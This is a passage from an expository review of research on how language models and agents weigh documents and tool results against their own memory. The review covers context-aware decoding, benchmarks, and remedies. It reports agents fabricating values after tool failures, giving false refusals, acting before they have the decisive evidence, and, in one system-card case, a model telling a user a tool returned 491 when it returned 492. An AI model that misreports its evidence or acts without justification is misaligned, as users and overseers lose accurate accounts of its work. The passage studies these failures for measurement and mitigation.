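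One question was about the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic, for agitation. The correct answer was 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a document. It repeated the document's dose when that was 30 or 45 mg, but still answered 20 mg when the document gave 3, 12 or 300 mg. Across the dataset, models followed the document less often as its value moved further from the correct answer, and when they had given a high probability to the answer they gave without it.

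Both tendencies were in the direction that Bayes' rule recommends, but they were too weak. The six models followed wrong documents much more often than they ignored correct ones. When only the remembered answer was right, they followed the document in 31.3% (Claude Opus) to 62.6% (GPT-3.5) of cases, but when only the document was right, they kept their wrong answer in 4.1% to 7.4%.

### An attempt to reconcile the results

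*Three Regimes* argues that these studies put models in different situations. In the first, the model sees one document, and the document's coherence matters most. In the second, the model's own answer is also an option, and what matters is how well the model has learned the fact. In the third, the task specifies which source to use.

The paper tests the idea on 450 questions, split equally among obscure, moderately popular and famous subjects, as measured by Wikipedia page views. Each document was a single sentence that confidently gave a wrong answer, such as "The director of *Supercock* is David Nutter" for a film that Gus Trikonis directed. In the second situation, the model answered from memory and received the sentence in the next turn. In the third, the prompt for 100 of the questions told the model either to use only the document or to use its own knowledge. The table shows how often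 each model gave the document's answer.

| Model | Document alone | After giving its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |

When told to use only the document, all five models followed it essentially every time.

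In the second situation, both models switched to the document's answer less often when the subject was famous. GPT-5.5 switched for 94.6% of the obscure subjects and 71.0% of the famous ones, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 95.3% and 71.7%. With the document alone, neither model showed much difference between obscure and famous subjects.

The paper attributes the drop between the first two columns to the model's earlier commitment. But the prompt in the second situation also included a warning that a new source disagreed, which alone could make a model more cautious. Quoting the model's earlier answer in a single turn, without this warning, barely affected GPT-5.5, which still followed the document 98.2% of the time. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the commitment from the effect of the warning. The last column also partly measures whether the model follows instructions, because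 the prompt included a warning that the document might contain errors and an instruction not to use it.

The paper does not test its explanation for the original disagreement. Its account of the role of coherence is based on the earlier studies, and its own documents were all plain assertions of the same kind.

Real documents may cause less trouble than these artificial ones. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, reports that knowledge conflicts are rare in documents retrieved to check real claims, and that synthetic tests exaggerate how often models reject what they read. Her group also found that models updated their answers less readily for facts that change over time or that people dispute than for facts that never change. This is more worrying for search, because documents are most useful for facts that change.

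A model's response to a document that contradicts its memory can depend on whether the document is supplied as text or as a picture, though the format shouldn't affect how much weight the document gets. Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, gave 13 models the same contradictory passage either as text or as a picture of that text. On one dataset, Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently followed the picture 2.5 times as often as the text, and GPT-5.4 about 1.4 times as often. GPT-4o favored the picture on that dataset and the text on another.

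### Familiar facts and invented ones

Memory can also influence how well a model reasons about a document that doesn't contradict what it remembers. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics, such as the Apollo program, and wrote 12 questions about each. They then made ten versions of every article, replacing the real names, dates and numbers with invented ones. Hand-written rules kept the logic intact, so if 9 injured and 5 dead made 14 casualties in the original, the new numbers also had to add up.

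All nine models were less accurate on the invented versions:

| Model | Real articles | Invented versions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.7% | 92.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 93.7% | 90.3% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 91.8% | 88.8% |
| Gemma-4 26B | 87.3% | 85.9% |
| OLMo-3 7B Think | 80.9% | 75.6% |

The losses were larger, at 6.5 to 8.1 points, on reasoning questions whose answers changed with the names and numbers. One small model had the largest single loss, 15.7 points, on questions that required inference rather than arithmetic or dates. Increasing GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning effort did not shrink the gap.

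The models could have lost these points without ignoring the invented articles. On a real article, memory and text agree, so a model that misreads the text can still answer correctly from memory. The invented version removes this help. A score on familiar documents therefore overstates how well a model reads unfamiliar ones, by a few points for the best models.

Tighidet and colleagues also checked whether the wrong answers came straight from memory. Only 1.0% to 3.2% of the errors on reasoning questions about invented versions matched the answer for the real article, so they conclude that direct recall is not the main cause. But an article that no longer mentions Apollo, NASA or 1969 gives a model few cues for recalling the Moon landing, whereas the passage about the war with Taiwan kept nearly all of its original cues. Accuracy was lowest when the researchers replaced about half of the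 names and numbers, and it partly recovered when they replaced all of them. This fits the idea that mixing real and altered facts causes an additional conflict.

### Inside the model

In a language model, *attention heads* move information from earlier words in the prompt to the position where the model is writing. *Feed-forward layers* process each position separately and seem to hold much of what the model learned about the world.

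*Three Regimes* summarizes research that traces a model's neglect of a document to two failures. Some attention heads lose the document's content when they should pass it on, and some feed-forward layers add too much stored knowledge. Other research cited there identified heads that mostly retrieve stored knowledge and heads that mostly pass on the context, though a head can do both.

Adding a document also affects whether a model answers from memory, regardless of the document's content. In one study that the paper cites, after researchers added a passage, even an irrelevant one, six models changed the answer they would have given from memory in more than 60% of cases.

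A model may still represent the answer it doesn't give. *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham Van and Tran, 2026) cites work that found models internally represented both the document's answer and the remembered one when they output only one. This resembles the probe results for the three-legged ostrich, and the same caution about probes applies.

### Context-aware decoding

*Context-aware decoding* (CAD), which *Trusting Your Evidence* (2023) introduced, applies the contrastive formula from the previous section to a document instead of an image. In terms of probabilities, each candidate word y gets a score of

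P(y | document, question)^(1 + α) / P(y | question)^α,

and the scores are then rescaled to add up to 1. The model also takes into account the words it has already written. With α = 0, this is ordinary decoding.

Take the town whose population is 48,000 according to the model's memory and 61,400 according to a document. To keep the arithmetic simple, treat each number as one word and set α to 1:

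| | 48,000 | 61,400 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability without the document | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Probability with the document | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Score | 0.60² / 0.90 = 0.40 | 0.40² / 0.10 = 1.60 |
| Final probability | 20% | 80% |

The document raises the probability of the answer 61,400 from 10% to 40%, and CAD raises it further to 80%. CAD would raise it by the same amount if 61,400 were a misprint.

Dividing by a small probability can also produce nonsense. A word that has a 1% probability with the document and 0.001% without it would score 0.01² / 0.00001 = 10, more than either population figure. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, therefore treats the list of words the method may choose from as part of the method. Restricting the list to words that are reasonably likely with the document prevents this error.

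Pham Van and Tran tested CAD on GRACE, a benchmark that presents each question in four versions, changing only the supplied facts. The facts come from Wikidata, a public database. The four versions differ as follows: the facts are correct, lack a necessary fact, contain a wrong fact in its place, or contain both the right fact and the wrong one. The score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining to answer counts as zero.

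They also tested AdaCAD, a variant that amplifies the document's influence more when the document changes the model's predictions more. With correct facts, AdaCAD raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 55.7 to 66.8, the highest of any method they tried. Over all four versions, AdaCAD lowered the score from 27.5 to 15.0, and CAD lowered it to 16.3.

CAD and AdaCAD did the most harm when the model knew the answer but the supplied facts were wrong. In these 267 cases, the model gave a wrong answer 19.9% of the time with ordinary decoding, 47.9% with CAD and 69.7% with AdaCAD. Each method was right in only 11% to 13% of the cases, so CAD and AdaCAD mostly turned refusals into wrong answers.

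AdaCAD sets its strength by the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which measures how far apart the predictions with and without the document are. Swapping the two sets of predictions doesn't change the divergence, so it can show that they disagree but not which is right. On the wrong versions, AdaCAD's average strength was 0.375 when the model's memory was right and 0.367 when it was wrong.

Augenstein reports a broader comparison of methods for making models use documents, ranging from prompts to changes inside the model. Again, no method was clearly best.

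### Training on altered passages

Longpre and colleagues changed the training data instead. For every retrieved passage that contained the answer, they added a copy with a different answer and trained the model to give that one. For the question about the First World War, such a pair contributes a loss of

−ln P(Germany | question, original passage) − ln P(Taiwan | question, altered passage).

A model that answers from memory assigns probabilities to "Germany" and "Taiwan" that don't change with the passage. It does best by giving each answer 0.5, for a total loss over the two passages of 2 × ln 2, or 1.39 nats. A model that uses the passage can bring the loss close to zero. Pairing photographs in VQA v2 created the same incentive to use the supplied evidence.

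As intended, the training reduced the memorization ratio from 29.5% to 2.6% on altered passages from the training set. Accuracy on unaltered passages fell from 70.9% to 64.9% for questions from the training set, but rose from 32.9% to 40.0% for new questions whose answers had not appeared in training, and from 21.4% to 25.8% for news questions.

This is better evidence than a higher score on VQA-CP, because the new questions were ordinary and nobody had reversed their answers to suit the method. But every passage in these tests supported the answer counted as correct, so a model that always followed the passage would have done well. The training also rewards agreement with false passages, such as one saying that the United States declared war on Taiwan.

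Lee and colleagues found that fine-tuning on conflicts also made models treat text and pictures of text somewhat more evenly. Most of the other remedies they tried, including prompts, did little.

### Follow the document or weigh it

The case for always following the document is strongest when the user wants to know what is in it. Someone who asks for the notice period in a contract wants the one in that contract, not the usual one. Following the document also lets a company correct an assistant by updating a file, and lets a reader check the answer against its source. Longpre and colleagues add that a model that keeps relying on memory cannot keep up with changing facts.

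The argument against always following supplied documents is that they can be wrong, and the model's own answer is sometimes better. In May 2024, Google's search summaries included advice to put glue on pizza and to eat rocks, apparently because the search had returned a joke and a satirical article. Wu and colleagues conclude that a model should judge between its sources rather than repeat whatever it reads.

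Wording the question precisely resolves part of this dispute. "What does this leaflet give as the maximum dose?" and "What is the maximum dose?" can have different correct answers, and the results of *Three Regimes* suggest that at least some models can follow this distinction. The dispute remains for the second question when the leaflet is supplied to help answer it.

Pham Van and Tran argue that no fixed rule can settle it. Let π be the share of documents that are right in a given setting, and score a correct answer as +1, a wrong one as −1 and no answer as 0. Any rule that takes no account of π has an average score of

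S(π) = π × S(when documents are right) + (1 − π) × S(when documents are wrong),

which is a straight line. Always following the document scores 2π − 1. Suppose that memory is right 60% of the time, whether or not the document is. Always following memory then scores 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The document is the better source if π is above 60% and memory is the better one below that. At π = 90%, the scores are 0.8 and 0.2, and at π = 25% they are −0.5 and 0.2. Someone who knows π can choose the better rule each time, and no single rule can match that everywhere.

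Their own system therefore takes π as a setting. The model first writes down what it knows about the question, and a small trained network estimates how reliable each of these notes is. The model then reports what the document supports and what its own knowledge supports. A final component estimates the probability that each candidate answer is right and adjusts the candidates that come from the document:

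new odds = old odds × [π / (1 − π)] / [π₀ / (1 − π₀)].

Here π₀ is the share of correct documents in this component's training data, which was 25%. If the document's answer has a probability of 40%, its odds are 2 to 3. In a setting where 90% of documents are correct, the formula multiplies these odds by 27, which raises the probability to 95%. The system gives the most probable answer if its probability exceeds 50%, and otherwise declines to answer.

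On GRACE, with π set to 25%, the system scored 45.3 with Qwen3.5-35B and 35.0 with Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 29.4 and 27.5 for the best competing methods. When the researchers varied the share of correct documents and gave the system the true share, the system was never significantly worse than the best competitor. Its lead with Qwen was about 26 points when a quarter of the documents were correct, and disappeared as the share approached 100%.

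The results elsewhere were less clear. On ClashEval, where 89% of the documents contained an altered answer, the Llama version scored −29.1, which was 11 points above an ordinary reader but 20 points below a method that ignored the document and often declined to answer. The system also gave its answers an average 49% probability of being right, but only 18% were. On questions about housing law, where the model had little prior knowledge, the Qwen version scored 2.0 and an ordinary reader scored 11.4.

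The biggest practical difficulty is estimating π. In the main comparison, the researchers knew the true share because they had made the wrong documents. A company can estimate it by checking a sample, but the estimate will fail if the collection changes or if someone plants false documents on one topic. If π is uncertain, using it will help less, but the argument against fixed rules still holds.

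The straight line also describes the VQA fixes that gained on one distribution by losing on another. By Teney and colleagues' figures for UpDn, the strongest random-image penalty would help on a mixture of familiar and reversed VQA-CP questions only if more than 39% were reversed. AdaCAD makes the opposite trade, gaining when the evidence contradicts a mistaken memory and losing when the evidence is wrong. A benchmark with only one kind of conflict will favor methods that lean toward whichever source, memory or evidence, is correct in that conflict.

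### Disclosing the conflict

A model could report both the document's figure (61,400) and the one it remembers (48,000), instead of silently choosing one, and let the reader decide which to check. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side Is Not Enough*, tested how often five models do this: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

The researchers started with exam questions in health, psychology and economics, and kept those that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time. A language model then wrote a document arguing for a wrong answer. They added questions from two existing conflict benchmarks, and asked each model for a short justification and a final choice.

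Every prompt contained a conflict, but only about a third of the responses mentioned it. On all but one dataset, the models usually chose the document's answer. GPT-5.4 mentioned conflicts most often. Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek mentioned them more often in their reasoning than in the justification a user would read, so the user would miss some of the warnings.

Every model was more likely to keep its correct answer when it mentioned the conflict. Obvious errors are easier both to notice and to reject, so this doesn't prove that making models mention conflicts would improve their choices. Gemini and Qwen sometimes pointed out the conflict and still chose the document's answer.

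In a second experiment, the models had to use the documents in realistic tasks, such as expanding someone's study notes on chest injuries or updating an emergency department's protocol for treating them. The two most transparent models were Claude Sonnet 5, which refused more of the high-stakes tasks, and GPT-5.4, which usually did the work and corrected the false claim. Overall, the five models were not much more likely to mention the conflict when the stakes were higher.

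The plausibility of the false claim mattered far more. The models flagged nearly all the claims they had rated as impossible when asked separately, but only about a quarter of those they had rated as already established. This difference is partly to be expected, because a model that finds a claim convincing has no conflict to report. But all five models had answered the underlying questions correctly without the document, so a convincing document could apparently override what they knew without any sign of this in their answers.

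## Tool results and observations that agents disregard

A document in the prompt reaches the model before it starts to answer. An *agent*, a language model that calls tools in a loop, has to fetch its own evidence, so it has more ways to lose it. Five steps lead from the question to the reply:

1. The agent calls a tool, and the tool runs.
2. The result enters the context, the text that the model can read.
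3. The model updates its belief about the situation.
4. It acts on that belief.
5. It reports to the user.

Take again the town with 61,400 residents according to the database and 48,000 according to the model's memory. If an agent replies "48,000, according to the database", the user cannot tell which of three things went wrong:

| Result | What happened | What the agent should report |
|---|---|---|
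| Never requested | The agent did not query the database | That it has not checked |
| Missing | The query ran but returned no usable number | That the lookup failed |
| Ignored | The database returned 61,400 | 61,400, or both figures if it has reason for doubt |

Strictly, only the case where the agent ignored the result is evidence neglect, because in the other two it had no figure to ignore. In the opposite failure, the database returns a wrong figure, say 16,400, and the agent repeats it despite good reason to doubt it.

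### Results that the agent never requested

Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, examined 13 agents with simulated tools for tasks such as checking the weather or managing a calendar. Gurram counted an answer as fabricated if the agent reported a tool result when no tool had returned anything. The fabrication rate ranged from 0% for GPT-4o to 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and was 38.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. These rates are lower bounds, because the rule missed about a third of the cases that a language model judge flagged.

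Much of the problem came from the *harness*, the software that runs the model and its tools. In 462 of the 469 runs in which a proprietary model got no tool result, the model had written a tool call and a final answer in the same response. The harness accepted the final answer and stopped, so the call never ran and the user received the result the model had expected. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs with this harness and in 93.5% with its native tool-call format.

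Most of these models are old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. But the study also shows that a score can easily hide the failure. On 306 tasks, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 63.4% when a program compared the wording of its answers with reference texts. It scored 5.6% when Gurram checked which tools had run, with which inputs, and whether the values in the answer came from the tools' output.

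### Results that the agent does not open

Many harnesses save a long result to a file, which the agent must then open. Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of this in *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, using 158 multiple-choice questions and PHREEQC, a water chemistry simulator. Because the simulator always gives the same output for the same input, the researchers could rerun all 11,007 of the agents' simulations and determine whether an agent had computed the correct value, whether it had seen that value, and whether it had answered with it.

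One question asks for the pH after a reaction, and the options include 2.750 and 2.751. The simulator's report gives 2.751. GPT-5.1 also had the simulator write selected values to a file, which lists the pH as 2.75065. The model read only that file, truncated the number instead of rounding it, and answered 2.750.

The table shows GPT-5.2's results on questions with numerical answers, except that the share that skipped the report covers all the questions. Each of the last two columns counts only the runs that passed the previous stage.

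| How GPT-5.2 received the report | Skipped the report | Computed the value | Saw it | Answered with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 0% | 65.0% | 96.6% | 95.3% |
| File with a table of contents | 60.3% | 62.5% | 90.7% | 82.4% |
| The same, told to round correctly | 55.1% | 66.4% | 89.0% | 81.5% |
| The same, told to answer from the report | 0% | 63.1% | 95.4% | 98.8% |

Multiplying the last three columns shows that the agent computed, saw and used the correct value in about 60% of runs with the full text and 47% with the file. Most of the difference arose after the agent had seen the value. To rule out differences between simulations, the researchers also resumed the same runs after the simulation had finished, once under each condition. Accuracy was 71.2% with the full text and 61.8% with the file.

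Both files held the simulator's result, so the agents were not relying on memory here. They preferred a copy in a form they had chosen themselves. Telling them which file to trust solved the problem, but telling them to round did not. Claude Sonnet 4.6 skipped the report in only about a tenth of runs. GPT-5.4 skipped it in 42% of runs but lost no accuracy overall, because it also computed the correct value more often when it worked with files. Its final score therefore did not show that it often left the report unread.

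### Observations that do not change a belief

An agent can disregard a result that is already in its context. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, an agent may read that a knife is on the countertop and then reason that it still needs to find a knife. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026) collected 100 such cases from trained agents. They asked the agents about the neglected fact before the action, after the action but before its result, and after the result.

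Each question had a yes-or-no answer, such as "Is the key currently in the box?" The researchers measured

belief = [z(yes) − z(no)] with the history − [z(yes) − z(no)] without it,

where z is the model's score for a word, and the history is everything that has happened so far. The subtraction removes any general leaning towards "yes" or "no" on that question. They reversed the sign when the true answer was "no", so a positive value always means a correct belief. Suppose the key is in the box, and the scores for "yes" and "no" are 2.0 and 3.0 with the history and 1.5 and 1.0 without it. The belief is then −1.0 − 0.5 = −1.5, and the agent is wrong.

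Before the action, the agents' average belief was close to zero. After the action but before any result, it was strongly wrong, as though the agents had assumed an outcome. The observation then moved it only slightly in the right direction. Wang and colleagues call this *belief inertia*. In Bayesian terms, the assumed outcome acted as a strong prior, and the agents gave far too little weight to an observation that came from a simulator describing its own state.

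Adding a plain description of the true state to the history corrected the agents' beliefs and raised their success rate, so they could use the information when it was stated explicitly. The researchers had selected cases in which the agent neglected an observation, so the experiment shows how neglect develops but not how common it is.

One remedy has the agent write down what it expects its last action to have done, compare this with the observation, and update a summary of the situation before it acts again. With DeepSeek V3.2, the method raised success on unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks from 47.6% to 49.8%. Asking the model to reflect several times used more text and reached only 46.3%. The gain was larger with training. When reinforcement learning included these steps, the success rate of Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, rose from 70.8% to 79.1%. By the method's own formula, the agent already has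 the observation when it writes down its expectation, so the expectation is not a real prediction, and the gains may come from the explicit comparison.

### Solutions that agents see but do not use

An observation can be valuable even if it doesn't contradict anything the agent believes. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) placed the complete solution to each task where agents would come across it. In Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Verified, which test command-line work and software repair, the solution was in a file named "solution.sh" in the working directory. In AppWorld, where agents manage things like emails and calendars, it was available through a command that, according to its help text, "returns the complete solution to this task".

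The table gives the range across three models: gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and a fine-tuned version of Cohere's Command A Reasoning. An agent counts as having used the solution if any of its commands referred to it.

| Benchmark | Runs in which the agent saw the solution | Runs in which it used the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | 91–100% | 0.3–6.3% |

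The agents don't seem to have avoided the solution deliberately, either because they suspected a trap or because they thought using it would be cheating. The researchers had GLM-4.7 classify the reasoning of two of the models in runs where they saw the solution but didn't use it. It found no runs in which the reasoning showed suspicion of a trap, and at most 4.9% in which it showed a preference for the agent's own approach. In 50% to 99.6% of these runs, depending on the model and benchmark, the reasoning never mentioned the solution. Written reasoning is an incomplete record of what a model does, but gpt-oss-120b also used the solution more often when it reasoned longer, which doesn't fit deliberate avoidance.

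When told to run the solution file on Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used it in 95% of runs and its success rate rose from 55.9% to 81.7%, so inability was not the main obstacle either. Asking it only to reflect on its observations when the file appeared raised use from 37% to 53%.

Adding a file-editing tool made gpt-oss-120b less likely to use what it found. With only a command line, it used the solution in 16.0% of SWE-Bench runs in one harness and 17.4% in another. With the editor as well, it did so in 8.4% and 11.3% of runs, respectively. The editor still raised its success rate on these tasks.

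More reasoning helped on some tasks. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used the solution in 11% of runs at low reasoning effort, 28% at medium and 37% at high. On AppWorld, the rate stayed below 1% at every level.

The researchers fine-tuned Command A Reasoning either on AppWorld tasks alone or on a broader set of command-line tasks. On AppWorld, the narrowly trained version used the solution at least once in ten attempts on 26.9% of tasks, compared with 41.5% for the broader one. The narrowly trained version solved more tasks on the first attempt (44.2% against 34.5%), but the broader version solved more when each had ten attempts. Training on the same kind of task does not always reduce use of the solution. On SWE-Bench, a version trained on software repair used it more often than the one trained on command-line tasks.

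Engländer and colleagues suspect that the training examples cause this. In these examples, tools nearly always return what the agent was looking for, so the model learns to fetch expected information and gets no practice noticing anything else. They tried three ways of training agents to use what they found, and none worked.

Agents shouldn't act on everything they find, because planted text could then easily mislead them. But these agents do not seem to have considered the solution and rejected it.

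### Actions without the decisive record

An agent can also act before it has the evidence to justify the action. If a customer asks for a refund of a duplicate charge, the agent should first check that the charge is a duplicate and that the rules allow a refund. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten combinations of model and harness on 656 cases, using a program to check what each agent had established before it acted.

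Eight of the ten combinations were right more than 90% of the time when they only had to judge whether a proposed action was justified. They did much worse when they had to investigate and act. In tasks that called for a single action, 37.0% to 66.9% of the runs with an attempted action included a premature one. The figure was 38.8% for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code and 45.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. When agents waited for the evidence, they nearly always carried out the action correctly.

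The researchers then applied a withheld-evidence test to three of the other models. They made one decisive record unavailable in 43 cases, which lowered the share of runs with an action by 37 to 45 percentage points. The agents still acted 66 times, in about half of the cases. In 65 of these, they had requested the missing record by calling the tool that normally supplies it. In a swapped-evidence test on 22 of the cases, the record showed that the action was not allowed, and the share of runs with an action fell by 55 to 70 percentage points. The two tests covered different subsets of cases, but an explicit contradiction seems to stop an agent more reliably than missing evidence does.

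### Reports of values that the tool did not return

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, isolated the last step, the report. Their benchmark has 1,024 items, with eight items for each of eight failure types in each of 16 fictional settings, such as a bank or a hospital. Each item asks for an exact value that only a tool can supply, such as an account balance, but the tool never returns a usable value, however often the model calls it. Because the accounts and patients are invented, the model cannot know the answer from training.

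Suppose the tool reports success but returns "#Zx!!" as the balance. The researchers sort the possible replies into four kinds:

- an honest report that the tool returned something unreadable;
- an unfaithful refusal, such as a false claim that the assistant has no access to balances;
- a hedged answer, which passes on "#Zx!!" with a warning;
- a fabrication, which states an invented balance or passes on "#Zx!!" as the balance without a warning.

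Unfaithful refusals and fabrications both count as dishonest. The main analysis covers Gemini 2.5 Flash's responses to the 688 items that asked for something the tool was supposed to provide. When the system prompt included an instruction to base the answer on the tool's value, as a company's prompt might, 14.10% of responses were dishonest, nearly all of them fabrications. Without that instruction, the rate was 10.17%.

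| What the tool returned | Dishonest, neutral prompt | Dishonest, told to rely on the tool |
|---|---|---|
| "OK", with the value redacted | 30.2% | 45.3% |
| "OK", with a corrupted value | 16.3% | 23.3% |
| "OK", with stale or expired data | 7.0% | 18.6% |
| "OK", without the necessary field | 11.6% | 14.0% |
| "OK", with an empty result | 5.8% | 8.1% |
| "OK", with the data cut off before the value | 8.1% | 3.5% |
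| Server error | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Timeout | 1.2% | 0.0% |

The model reported failures honestly when the tool signaled them, but often didn't when it had to infer them from the contents of the tool's result. The label "dishonest" covers errors that differ greatly in seriousness. A reply that gives the balance as "[REDACTED]" counts as a fabrication, but it is much less likely to mislead people than an invented balance of $4,182.30.

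The researchers also examined the standard prompts of nine frameworks for building agents. None included instructions for handling a failed tool. When the researchers tested three of these prompts, the dishonest rate ranged from 12.06% to 24.67%, though they used a somewhat different procedure to measure the highest rate.

### A line that declares the retrieval status

The most effective remedy was a short addition to the prompt that required the model to begin its answer with either "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED", and to choose "FAILED" whenever the tool had not returned a usable value. Its examples of such failures included an empty result, a redacted placeholder and unreadable text. The rate of dishonest responses fell from 14.10% (97 responses) to 0.87% (6 responses). The addition corrected 92 items and made one worse.

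Telling the model to verify the result without giving it a status to declare worked less well. The rate was 6.54% when this instruction was added to the one to rely on the tool, and 4.51% when it replaced that one. Sethi and colleagues conclude that the model needs to be given an alternative to answering. The best-performing instruction may owe part of its advantage to its examples, which closely match the failures in the test.

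The remedy also worked with the three framework prompts, although 3.56% to 6.09% of responses remained dishonest. Other software can read the status line automatically. When the model wrote "FAILED" there, its report was honest more than 99.6% of the time, but the model fabricated an answer in almost half of the cases where it left the line out.

The test has the same weakness as VQA-CP, since the same response is always correct. A model that declared "FAILED" every time would get a perfect score but be useless with a working tool. To rule this out, the researchers would have to measure how often the instruction makes a model reject valid results. They also validated the judge on only 30 labels, which one person checked.

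### Partial data that look complete

A status line can only help if the model notices that something is missing. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, an independent study from November 2026 by Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, shows that this can be difficult. The researchers gave four agents 30 multi-step tasks with real files and databases, and made tools fail in nine ways over 2,100 runs. In one case, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table, and the agent added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750.

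Partial data led to a wrong or unsupported answer in 38.3% of runs, compared with 15.3% when the system denied access and 17.3% across all failures. A second test varied only what the tool returned at the same point in the same tasks. The rate of such answers was 35.2% with partial data, 19.8% with an empty result and 16.0% with a message that the data were unavailable.

The two studies' results on truncated data seem to conflict. In the tests by Sethi and colleagues, truncation was one of the least harmful failures, probably because the requested value was visibly missing, whereas a model can still compute a total from half a sales table. The results also differ for explicit errors, which caused no dishonest reports in the simpler test when models were told to rely on the tool. In the longer tasks, agents could try to find the answer another way and get it wrong, and two of the four models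 were old Llama models.

Telling the agents never to invent a value lowered the overall rate from 17.3% to 13.7%, but did not help with partial data, where the rate went from 38% to 40%. An agent that adds up the rows it received does not appear to be inventing anything. Without reasoning, the rate for partial data rose to 52%. Kaynar and colleagues did not test tools that declare the status of their results. If a tool reported how many rows it should have returned, the agent could compare that number with the rows it received.

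### A correct answer with a false report

An agent can also receive one value from a tool and report a different one. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports its tests of the model, describes automated audits in which the model sometimes claimed that a tool had returned the expected result when the actual result was wrong or surprising. In one example, a tool returned 492 for a math problem whose correct answer was 491, and the model told the user that the tool had returned 491.

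The researchers first looked at *features*, patterns in the model's activations that they associate with particular concepts. Some of the active features related to bugs and deception, so they investigated whether the model had meant to deceive. They traced which features had influenced the answer and found two competing processes. One attended to the tool result and favored a number ending in 92. The other, which prevailed, attended to an answer ending in 91 that the model had computed while reading the problem, before it called the tool.

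Anthropic concluded that the model had not inserted the number "491" in order to deceive. But features related to deception became active just after it wrote the number, and a tool that describes activations in words produced phrases about a deceptive response at the same point. When the researchers had the model continue the conversation as the user, it wrote replies such as "hmm, are you sure?" They take this as evidence that the model recognized the discrepancy once it had made the statement.

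If the user wanted the solution to the problem, the model was right to prefer 491. But it misreported its evidence, and a user who relied on its reply would not learn that the tool was broken. An honest reply would give 491 and mention that the tool returned 492. The card traces one episode in detail and does not report how often this happens.

### Trust in corrupted results

Agents also make the opposite mistake of trusting false tool results, and this is at least as common in tests designed to find it. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models three tools: a web search, a second language model that summarized documents, and a program that ran code. They altered the part of each result that mattered for the answer, then measured how often the false content appeared in the final answer (*adoption*) and how often it appeared when the model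 had answered the question correctly without the tool (*override*).

| Tool | Adoption, plausible error | Adoption, unrelated or very large error | Override, plausible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 12.6% | 56.4% |
| Summaries by another model | 40.1% | – | 26.8% |
| Code execution | 35.5% | 24.5% | 33.5% |

For a question about the German chancellor, the plausible error was the former chancellor Olaf Scholz, and the unrelated error was "11". Newer frontier models did only somewhat better. On a subset of the search questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted the plausible error about half the time, and their override rates were between 33% and 40%.

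Some of this reliance on tools is reasonable. A model can't name from memory someone who took office last month, and models adopted tool results most often for facts that change quickly. Following a calculator is usually sensible too, because it makes far fewer arithmetic errors than the model does. But it isn't reasonable to accept absurd results, and models still adopted about a quarter of the numbers that were wrong by a factor of 2 to 101. They also abandoned correct answers about facts that never change. All 14 had correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II after a corrupted search.

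For calculations, six of the models adopted 40.2% of the false outputs from the code tool, but only 1.8% when the user supplied the same outputs in the prompt. The models also had no tool to call in the second case, which may explain some of the difference.

Only 4.2% of the final answers that adopted false search or code results included a warning to the user. Yet in their reasoning, two Qwen models mentioned a conflict in about nine out of ten such code runs and wrote down the correct value in about two thirds. They had computed the right number themselves, as Claude Opus 4.6 did with 491, but they then reported the tool's number.

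Agents also accept true results that answer the wrong question. Gurram secretly changed one input in an agent's first tool call, for example replacing London with Manchester in a weather request. When the altered call ran without errors, the agents got wrong answers on 67% of the tasks they had answered correctly without the change.

When Yang and colleagues prompted the models to compare search results with their prior knowledge, adoption fell from 75.4% to 67.6%, but accuracy with correct results also fell, from 94.2% to 90.9%. Prompting the models to use further tool calls to verify conflicts lowered adoption only to 70.0% and left accuracy unchanged. Labeling the reliability of a search result had little effect, with adoption at 74.9% for "High" and 70.3% for "Low".

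### Why training agents to defer would make this worse

Training an agent to follow its tools more closely, so that it stops ignoring their results, would reward copying the tool's answer. If every tool result in training were correct, an agent that always copied would score perfectly and have no reason to learn to recognize wrong results.

Consider only the conflicts in which either the tool or the model's memory is right, but not both. Suppose an agent follows the tool in 90% of the cases where the tool is right and in 60% of those where memory is right. If the tool is right in a share s of these conflicts, the agent's accuracy is

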